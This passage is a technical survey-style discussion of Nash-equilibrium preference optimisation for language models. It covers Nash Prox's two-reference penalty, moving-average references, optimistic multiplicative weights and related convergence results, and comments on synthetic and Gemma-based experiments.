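The condition may not be necessary. When an algorithm can set probabilities directly, mirror descent converges for any penalty strength if its steps are short enough. Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether the condition comes from their proof or from the method itself. They found that Online IPO's exploitability fluctuated when the penalty was weak, but this is weak evidence of instability, because exploitability can fluctuate even while a policy moves steadily closer to an equilibrium in KL divergence.

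### Adding a second reference

Their remedy is to strengthen the penalty without pulling the policy harder towards the original reference. In outer step t, the first player's payoff is

π₁ᵀAπ₂ − τ₀ KL(π₁‖π_ref) + τ₀ KL(π₂‖π_ref) − τ KL(π₁‖π_t) + τ KL(π₂‖π_t).

The penalty of strength τ pulls towards π_t, and the solution becomes π_{t+1}, as in COMAL. The penalty of strength τ₀ always pulls towards the original reference. If τ₀ = 0, the update is exactly the outer step that COMAL approximates.

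The two penalties combine into one. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the policy, their sum is (τ₀ + τ) times the KL divergence from a geometric mixture of the references, which gives π_ref weight τ₀/(τ₀ + τ) and π_t the rest. The solution satisfies

π_{t+1} ∝ π_ref^(τ₀/(τ₀+τ)) · π_t^(τ/(τ₀+τ)) · exp(Aπ_{t+1}/(τ₀+τ)).

The inner game is therefore an ordinary penalised game with a stronger penalty, and any solver for such games can handle it.

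When the policies stop changing, π_{t+1} = π_t = π, and the equation reduces to π ∝ π_ref · exp(Aπ/τ₀), which defines the regularized equilibrium for the original reference. The moving penalty τ cancels, so it affects the intermediate policies but not the policy at which they stop.

In the three-response game with τ₀ = 0.1 and τ = 0.4, the first outer step from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is the same as with full resets at τ = 0.5, because both references are still the starting policy. The paths then separate, with full resets leading to the unregularized equilibrium and two references leading to the same biased equilibrium as a single fixed reference with τ = 0.1.

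### What the original reference guarantees

Keeping the original penalty gives the current policy a convergence rate, which full resets with KL divergence lack. If π_reg is the regularized equilibrium and each outer step is exact, then

KL(π_reg‖π_{t+1}) ≤ τ/(τ₀ + τ) · KL(π_reg‖π_t).

The experiments use τ = 10τ₀. Each exact outer step then multiplies the divergence by at most 10/11, so 49 steps reduce it at least a hundredfold.

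The original penalty also limits drift throughout training. In the equation for π_{t+1}, the change in log-odds since the start is τ/(τ₀ + τ) times its value at π_t, plus at most 1/(τ₀ + τ) from the payoffs. The change starts at zero, and if it is no larger than 1/τ₀ at one step, it is no larger than 1/τ₀ at the next, so it never exceeds 1/τ₀.

For unfinished inner solves, Tiapkin and colleagues measure how much the derivative of the penalised objective still differs between responses. At an exact solution it is the same for all of them. If ε is the square of half the largest difference, averaged over prompts, then after t outer steps

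KL(π_reg‖π_t) ≤ (1 + τ₀/(2τ))^(−t) · KL(π_reg‖π_ref) + 2ε/τ₀².

The last term doesn't shrink with more outer steps, and it is large when τ₀ is small. With τ₀ = 0.01, keeping the term below 0.01 nats requires the derivatives to agree to within about 0.0014, which is hard for a language model that learns from sampled comparisons.

### What the complete theorem assumes

The full guarantee covers self-play gradients inside the proximal loop and holds with high probability. It places several conditions on how the parameters determine the policy:

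- Small changes in the parameters must cause only small changes in the probabilities and the objective's gradient.
- A small gradient must imply low exploitability, apart from an error that reflects what the model can't represent.
- The gradient noise must have thin tails, which the algorithm ensures by clipping large values.

A policy with a separate logit for each response meets these conditions if the algorithm applies a correction that keeps probabilities from becoming too small. For more general policies, the proof requires a non-degenerate Fisher information matrix, which roughly means that every change in the parameters must noticeably change the policy. Large neural networks usually don't meet this requirement, because many parameter settings produce nearly the same outputs.

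The table shows how the required work grows as the target exploitability ε in the penalised game shrinks, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| policy | gradient updates | preference comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| one prompt, separate logit for each response | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
| many prompts, non-degenerate Fisher matrix | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ |

Halving ε therefore takes 4 times as many comparisons in the first case and 16 times as many in the second. The number of comparisons grows faster than the number of updates because the batches must keep growing. With batches of constant size, exploitability would stop falling at some level because of noise in the moving best response.

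These orders are the same as for self-play without the outer loop, but the theorem now holds for any τ₀ up to 1, because the loop makes τ large enough for the combined penalty to meet the stability condition. The constants, which the orders leave out, can be very large. For three equally likely responses and τ₀ = 1, the paper's formulas require a combined penalty of about 58 and about 530 outer steps to reduce the divergence a hundredfold. At τ₀ = 0.01, the value in the synthetic experiments, the combined penalty would have to be about 10¹³¹. The theorem shows that τ₀ needs no minimum in principle, but it doesn't explain why the method works at the settings people use.

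### Replacing resets with a moving average

Nash Prox is the practical version. It trains the model with a squared error like Online IPO's, except that the log-probability ratio uses the geometric mixture of the two references. It also replaces resets with an exponential moving average of the model's weights. After every update, the weights of the moving reference become

θ_target ← (1 − κ) θ_target + κ θ,

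where κ is between 0 and 1. If each response has its own logit, averaging the weights gives a geometric average of the policies. In a neural network it does so only approximately.

The parameters from j updates ago have a weight proportional to (1 − κ)^j, so the average mainly reflects the last 1/κ updates. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore treat 1/κ as the effective number of inner steps. At κ = 1, the moving reference always equals the current policy, so its penalty has no effect, as when the reference is reset after every inner step. The method is then Online IPO with a smaller step. At κ = 0, the second reference never moves, and the policy approaches a more biased equilibrium with penalty strength τ₀ + τ.

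A moving-average reference can work with a memory shorter than the interval needed between hard resets. In the game where one player minimises xy and the other maximises it, with η = τ = 0.1 and no original reference, hard resets must be at least 19 inner steps apart to bring the players closer to equilibrium. A moving average already does so with a memory, 1/κ, of about 11 steps. Its reference follows the policy smoothly, so the penalty never drops to zero as it does immediately after a reset.

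Tiapkin and colleagues found it useful to slow the average down during training by setting κ_t = 1/(ct + 1). For c = 0.3, the effective number of inner steps grows from 1 to about 750 over 2,500 updates. Early in training, the reference follows the policy closely, so the policy can move quickly. Later the reference changes slowly, so each proximal step is solved more accurately.

Moving-average references are also used outside preference games. DeepNash takes its new references from a running average of its parameters, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proposes a moving-average reference for language models trained to maximise a reward.

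### Experiments with synthetic preferences

Tiapkin and colleagues tested Nash Prox on random games with 100 responses, where the preference probabilities depend on a 2 × 2 matrix that serves as the prompt. No Bradley–Terry model fits these games. The policy was a small neural network, the original reference was uniform, and the penalties were τ₀ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and averaged the results over 25 random seeds.

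Nash Prox reached lower exploitability in the penalised game than Online IPO, Online DPO, Nash-MD and Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO). Online DPO diverged. EGPO takes a trial step to stabilise each update, but this wasn't enough to stabilise the neural network. These games test stability better than preferences with a single consistent ranking do, but exploitability here measures distance from the regularized equilibrium, so the result doesn't show whether Nash Prox removes bias.

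Moving averages gave lower exploitability than hard resets at intervals of 10, 100 and 1,000 updates. The decreasing-κ schedule did about as well as the best constant κ and was less sensitive to tuning.

In rock-paper-scissors with τ₀ = 0.01, EGPO did better at first and Nash Prox did better later. Both followed more stable paths than Online IPO. However, exploitability didn't fall steadily for any of the three, so the second reference doesn't eliminate the fluctuations that motivated it.

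### Experiments with a language model

The language-model test began with Gemma-3-4B fine-tuned on example conversations. This fine-tuned model was both the original reference and the starting point for training, which made one pass over about 80,200 prompts using small adapter modules. A 2-billion-parameter preference model compared responses during training. Gemma-3-27B, which took no part in training, judged the final models on separate prompts. The table shows win rates with 99.9% confidence intervals.

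| model | against starting model | against Online DPO | against Online IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 93.3% ± 1.1 | – | 52.8% ± 1.7 |
| Online IPO | 93.6% ± 1.1 | 47.2% ± 1.7 | – |
| Nash Prox | 94.3% ± 1.0 | 53.4% ± 1.7 | 56.3% ± 1.7 |

Nash Prox beat Online IPO and Online DPO, but the judging procedure makes the margins look larger than they are. Tiapkin and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and dropped the comparisons in which its choice changed with the order, about 40% of the total. Counting those as ties would reduce Nash Prox's win rates to roughly 54% against Online IPO and 52% against Online DPO. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

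Tiapkin and colleagues chose each method's settings by its win rate against the starting model. The best τ₀ was 0.01 for Online IPO and Online DPO but 0.001 for Nash Prox. With τ = 10τ₀, the combined penalty in Nash Prox was 0.011, almost the same as in Online IPO. The main difference between the penalties was that 0.01 of the Nash Prox total pulled towards a moving reference.

Nash Prox may therefore have won because it was freer to move away from the original model, rather than because its training was more stable. But the search also tried τ₀ = 0.001 for the rival methods, and they did better with the stronger penalty. This fits the claim that a moving reference makes it workable to penalize divergence from the original reference only weakly. Reporting the models' KL divergence from the original reference would have helped separate the two explanations.

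At τ₀ = 0.001, the guaranteed limit on drift is also very loose. It allows the log-odds between two responses to change by 1,000 nats, although no response in the experiment was longer than 256 tokens. The short training run and small learning rate probably limited drift much more than the penalty did.

Nash Prox has to store the moving reference, but with adapters this takes little extra memory. Each training run took about 11 hours on two A100 processors. Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD and EGPO because they estimated that the available implementations would need about a thousand processor-hours for each setting.

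### A guaranteed win rate or a trusted starting point

The two approaches have different guarantees when every outer step is exact. The win rates in the table come from the preference model.

| | full resets | original reference kept |
|---|---|---|
| limit | unregularized equilibrium | regularized equilibrium |
| win rate of the limit | at least 50% against every opponent | at least 50% against opponents no further from the reference |
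| change in log-odds from the original model | up to 1/τ per outer step, with no overall limit | at most 1/τ₀ in total |
| divergence left after an outer step | no general bound below 100% | at most τ/(τ₀ + τ) |
| effect of a constant payoff error of 0.05 | 0.05/τ nats per outer step | at most 0.05/τ₀ nats in total |

Full resets are best justified when the preference model is accurate even for unusual responses and its preferences contain real cycles. If the model is wrong about responses far from its training data, the 50% guarantee is based partly on those mistaken preferences, and people may not prefer the resulting policy.

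Keeping the original reference makes more sense when the starting model is known to behave well and the preference model hasn't been checked on responses unlike the starting model's. But the protection this gives depends on which model is the reference, a choice that *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* describes as overlooked. The safety experiments with Magnetic Preference Optimization suggested that penalising distance from a model that gives unsafe answers preserves those answers.

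τ₀ determines how much the two targets differ in practice. At τ₀ = 0.001, an opponent whose KL divergence from the reference is 100 nats larger than the policy's can win at most 60% of the time. At τ₀ = 0.01, the same opponent could in principle win every comparison, but the log-odds between two responses can't change by more than 100 nats.

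## Can the unregularized equilibrium be reached without resets?

The unregularized equilibrium can be reached without resets, at least when the payoffs are exact. Optimistic multiplicative weights reaches it by predicting the next payoff. Other methods play a running average of past policies, or keep the reference fixed and gradually weaken the penalty. Sampled preferences cause difficulties for all three, and no one appears to have compared any of them with proximal resets on a language model.

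### Predicting the next payoff

An implicit step needs the payoffs against the policy it is about to produce. Optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU) estimates them by assuming that payoffs will change as much in this step as they did in the last one. The prediction is Aπ_t + (Aπ_t − Aπ_{t−1}), which gives the update

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t · exp(η(2Aπ_t − Aπ_{t−1})).

In the second step of the three-response game with η = 0.3, this prediction is within 0.001 of the true payoffs against the new policy. The payoffs against the old policy, which mirror descent uses, differ from the true values by up to 0.008. Mirror-prox gets its estimate from a trial step, but OMWU reuses payoffs from the previous step, so it needs only one new set of payoffs per update.

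An OMWU step of size η therefore approximates an exact outer step with τ = 1/η. Near the equilibrium of the three-response game with η = 0.3, OMWU halves the KL divergence about every 175 steps, whereas mirror descent doubles it every 177.

At that step size, OMWU needs about 1,170 steps for a hundredfold reduction, compared with 450 inner steps for COMAL's settings. But OMWU also works with larger steps, and at η = 1 it needs about 98. The lowest total for resets in the earlier table was 234, which required knowing the best K. With exact payoffs, resets have no clear advantage in this game.

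### How fast OMWU converges

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, proved a rate for preference games that have at least one full-support equilibrium. Let L be the largest payoff in the game. If ηL < ½, then after a burn-in of T₀ steps the KL divergence from an equilibrium π⋆ is at most of order

ε · exp(−c η²ε³C²(t − T₀)).

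Here π⋆ is the equilibrium closest to the starting policy, as with exact resets, and ε is its smallest probability. The constant c doesn't depend on the game if ηL is fixed. C is the smallest possible ratio of the largest absolute payoff against a policy to that policy's distance from equilibrium, so it measures how strongly payoffs indicate that a policy is not an equilibrium.

The burn-in is necessary because the policy can get stuck near the boundary, close to an equilibrium among a few common responses, while a rare response beats it. The rare response's probability grows by a roughly constant factor per step, so the number of steps it needs to become common is proportional to its negative log-probability. Chen and colleagues use this argument to replace an exponential dependence on 1/ε with a polynomial one. For ten responses and ε = 0.05, the earlier rate by Wei and colleagues contains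 a factor of 10⁻⁶⁰, while the new rate contains ε³, or about 10⁻⁴.

Even a polynomial bound is too large to be useful for language models. For ordinary step sizes, the burn-in bound grows as n²/(C⁴ε⁶), where n is the number of responses and ε can't exceed 1/n. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ strings of 50 tokens, so 1/ε⁶ alone is at least 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

A later result also casts some doubt on the polynomial dependence. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves a geometric rate that is exponentially slow in 1/ε, and a matching lower bound, for zero-sum games with a unique full-support equilibrium. Near the boundary, even large changes in log-probability barely change the policy, so the payoffs barely change and the optimistic correction almost vanishes.

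The two results may be compatible. Lazarsfeld and colleagues cover all zero-sum games, not only symmetric ones, and their rate has no separate burn-in, so it must cover the slow stretch near the boundary. Near the equilibrium, a linear approximation gives a rate polynomial in the equilibrium's probabilities, so any exponential delay would have to come earlier. Chen and colleagues' burn-in bound deserves some caution until someone reconciles the two proofs.

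Convergence itself doesn't require the equilibrium to be unique or have full support. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, proved that OMWU converges to an equilibrium from any full-support start if η < 1/(3L), a bound that is at least ⅔ in a preference game. But the proof gives no rate, so in the realistic case where the equilibrium omits most responses, OMWU has the same kind of guarantee as exact resets with KL divergence.

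### Playing the running average

The average policy in self-play approaches equilibrium even when the current policy cycles. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a last-iterate guarantee by having the players play the average policy.

Each player runs a learning algorithm privately, which produces underlying policies x_1, x_2 and so on. In round t, the player plays their average, x̄_t, and observes payoffs against the opponent's average. The learning algorithm, however, needs payoffs against the opponent's latest underlying policy. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's policy, the player can recover them:

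Ax_t = t·Ax̄_t − (t − 1)·Ax̄_{t−1}.

For example, if a response has payoff 0.10 against the average of three policies and 0.05 against the average of four, its payoff against the fourth policy is 4 × 0.05 − 3 × 0.10 = −0.10. The underlying policies are the same as in ordinary self-play, so they may still cycle, but the policies the players actually use converge.

With η = ½ and a uniform start, OMWU's exploitability after T rounds is at most 4 log(n)/T, where n is the number of responses. In the three-response game, 88 rounds guarantee exploitability below 0.05, whereas the bound for Euclidean resets required about two trillion inner steps. With 10²⁵⁰ responses, the same guarantee would take about 46,000 rounds, and each round would need the exact payoff of every response.

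The reduction doesn't solve the main problem for neural policies. We can sample from the exact average by picking a past round at random and using that round's network, but this still requires keeping every network. Training one new network to imitate the average saves memory but introduces errors that the theorem doesn't cover.

The recovery formula also has little use in language-model training. It helps independent players who see only the results of the policies they play, but a developer who controls both copies of a model can sample from the underlying policies directly, run ordinary self-play and average at the end. Cai and colleagues call a similar shortcut trivial when discussing methods whose guarantee covers only the final step.

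### Weakening the penalty

Keeping the reference fixed and shrinking the penalty strength τ requires no averaging, but the step size η has to shrink too. At each step, overshooting increases the squared distance from the solution by a fraction proportional to η², while the penalty reduces it by a fraction of about 2ητ. If τ falls and η stays the same, the increase eventually exceeds the reduction. The largest safe η is therefore roughly proportional to τ, so the progress per step, which depends on ητ, is roughly proportional to τ².

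The table shows the effect in the three-response game, with the usual starting policy as the reference. The last two columns come from a linear approximation near each regularized equilibrium.

| τ | exploitability of the regularized equilibrium | longest stable η | fewest steps for a hundredfold reduction in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 3.9 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 0.0046 | 0.46 | 2,000 |
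| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.046 | 200,000 |

Language models give some responses very low probability, so the penalty strength τ must be very small. For a response with a log-probability of −300 nats under the reference policy, the earlier bound on its gain, τ log(1/π_ref(y)), falls below 0.05 only when τ is below about 0.00017. With that τ, Liu and colleagues' theorem would require about 170 million steps for a hundredfold reduction.

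Better inner steps help. Cai and colleagues cite a method by Cen, Wei and Chi that combines extragradient steps with an entropy penalty, which is equivalent to a uniform reference. It takes on the order of log(1/δ)/δ steps to reach exploitability δ. However, τ has to match the target from the start, so the guarantee applies only to the end of a run of known length. For a penalty that shrinks during training, they cite a result by Pattathil and colleagues (2023) that bounds exploitability at every step, at order T^(−1/4) up to logarithmic factors. They also found a gap in an earlier proof that claimed a rate of 1/T for repeatedly weakening the penalty, a rate that holds only at some of the steps.

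### What noisy preferences do

Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2022) found in *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that OMWU may not converge when payoffs are noisy. Abe and colleagues later wrote that OMWU kept orbiting the equilibrium in those experiments.

A linear approximation suggests why smaller steps don't reduce the error from noise. Near the equilibrium of the three-response game, each OMWU step with step size η removes a fraction of about 0.0436η² of the KL divergence, while independent noise with standard deviation σ adds about 0.33η²σ². Both terms are proportional to η², so they balance at a divergence of about 7.6σ² for any step size. With σ = 0.1, that is 0.076, more than half the starting value of 0.122.

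In a penalised game, the pull towards the solution is proportional to ητ instead, so smaller steps do reduce the effect of noise. With τ = 0.1, η = 0.01 and the same noise, the pull and the noise balance at about 0.0002 if the reference is already the equilibrium. This is an advantage of resets, although smaller steps also make each inner solve take longer.

OMWU can compensate for noise with larger batches. A single comparison has a standard deviation of up to ½, so reaching σ = 0.1 takes about 25 comparisons per response, and reducing the balance point a hundredfold takes 2,500. Reusing the previous round's payoff estimates also helps, because part of each error cancels in the next step. If every round uses new prompts, there are no earlier estimates to reuse, and the noise term is about five times larger.

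The averaging reduction is much more sensitive to noise because the recovery formula multiplies errors by t. In round 1,000, noise of 0.1 in the observed payoffs becomes about 140 in the recovered ones. When players see only the results of their own actions, Cai and colleagues therefore repeat the policy from update t for a number of rounds proportional to t⁴. A hundred updates then take more than two billion rounds. Exploitability falls as (n/T)^(1/5), up to logarithmic factors. A developer who samples from the underlying policies avoids this amplification, and the noise largely averages out.

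If the penalty τ shrinks over time, the remaining error is roughly proportional to η/τ, so η has to shrink faster than τ. But if both shrink too quickly, the policy stops moving before it reaches the equilibrium. Koshal and colleagues (2010) and Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2019) proved convergence under suitable schedules, but without a rate. Abe and colleagues, who cite this work, kept τ constant and used resets partly because such schedules are hard to choose.

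### Memory and judge calls

The table compares the methods for a language model that learns from batches of judged responses. "Other models" are the models that training requires besides the one it updates.

| method | guarantee with exact payoffs | main condition | other models | batches of comparisons | noisy preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| resets with KL divergence | converges, no general rate | accurate inner solves | reference and current opponent | one per inner step | smaller steps reduce the error, no proven rate |
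| OMWU | converges, geometrically after a burn-in with a full-support equilibrium | η below a fixed limit | last two policies | one per step, or two without reuse | can circle the equilibrium |
| running average with OMWU | log(n)/T | payoffs linear in each policy | all past policies, or a network that imitates their average | one per step | T^(−1/5) if players see only their own results |
| shrinking τ | T^(−1/4) | matching schedules for τ and η | original reference and current opponent | one per step | converges, no general rate |

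Resets and OMWU need similar amounts of memory. The number of judge calls depends on both the number and the size of the batches, and noise gives resets an advantage on this measure.

### The only comparison on preference matrices

Chen and colleagues compared OMWU with five other methods on synthetic preference games. The games had 10 responses for tabular policies, which store a probability for each response, and 100 for policies represented by a small neural network. One of the five methods was Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), with a reset every 1,000 steps. OMWU converged geometrically in every game with tabular policies, and it also did best with neural policies. Methods with a fixed penalty stopped improving at a level set by the penalty's strength, and MPO did not converge.

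This isn't good evidence against resets. Chen and colleagues used the version of MPO that keeps the opponent fixed between resets, which approaches explicit steps rather than proximal ones. They also limited each MPO update to ten gradient steps, and acknowledge that this may have been too few.

Another rival's failure makes the second explanation more plausible. ONPO, a later method by Zhang and colleagues, has the same update as OMWU when computed exactly, but Chen and colleagues approximated it with the same short inner optimisation. ONPO's failure must therefore come from the implementation or its settings, and MPO's may as well.

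The successful runs also used settings that the theory doesn't cover. The step size chosen for the games with 10 responses was at least 3.6 in the theorem's notation, where the limit is 1. For the neural policy, the loss compared pairs drawn uniformly from all 100 responses. Pairs drawn uniformly from a language model's possible outputs would almost all be gibberish, so a practical version would have to sample from the model, and its samples would rarely include unlikely responses. Chen and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test OMWU on a language model.

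Resets did beat OMWU in the three-player games of Abe and colleagues, but the payoffs in those games didn't come from a preference model. Small steps may also have held OMWU back, as they did in the three-response game, if it used the same step size of 0.1 that the resets used with exact payoffs.
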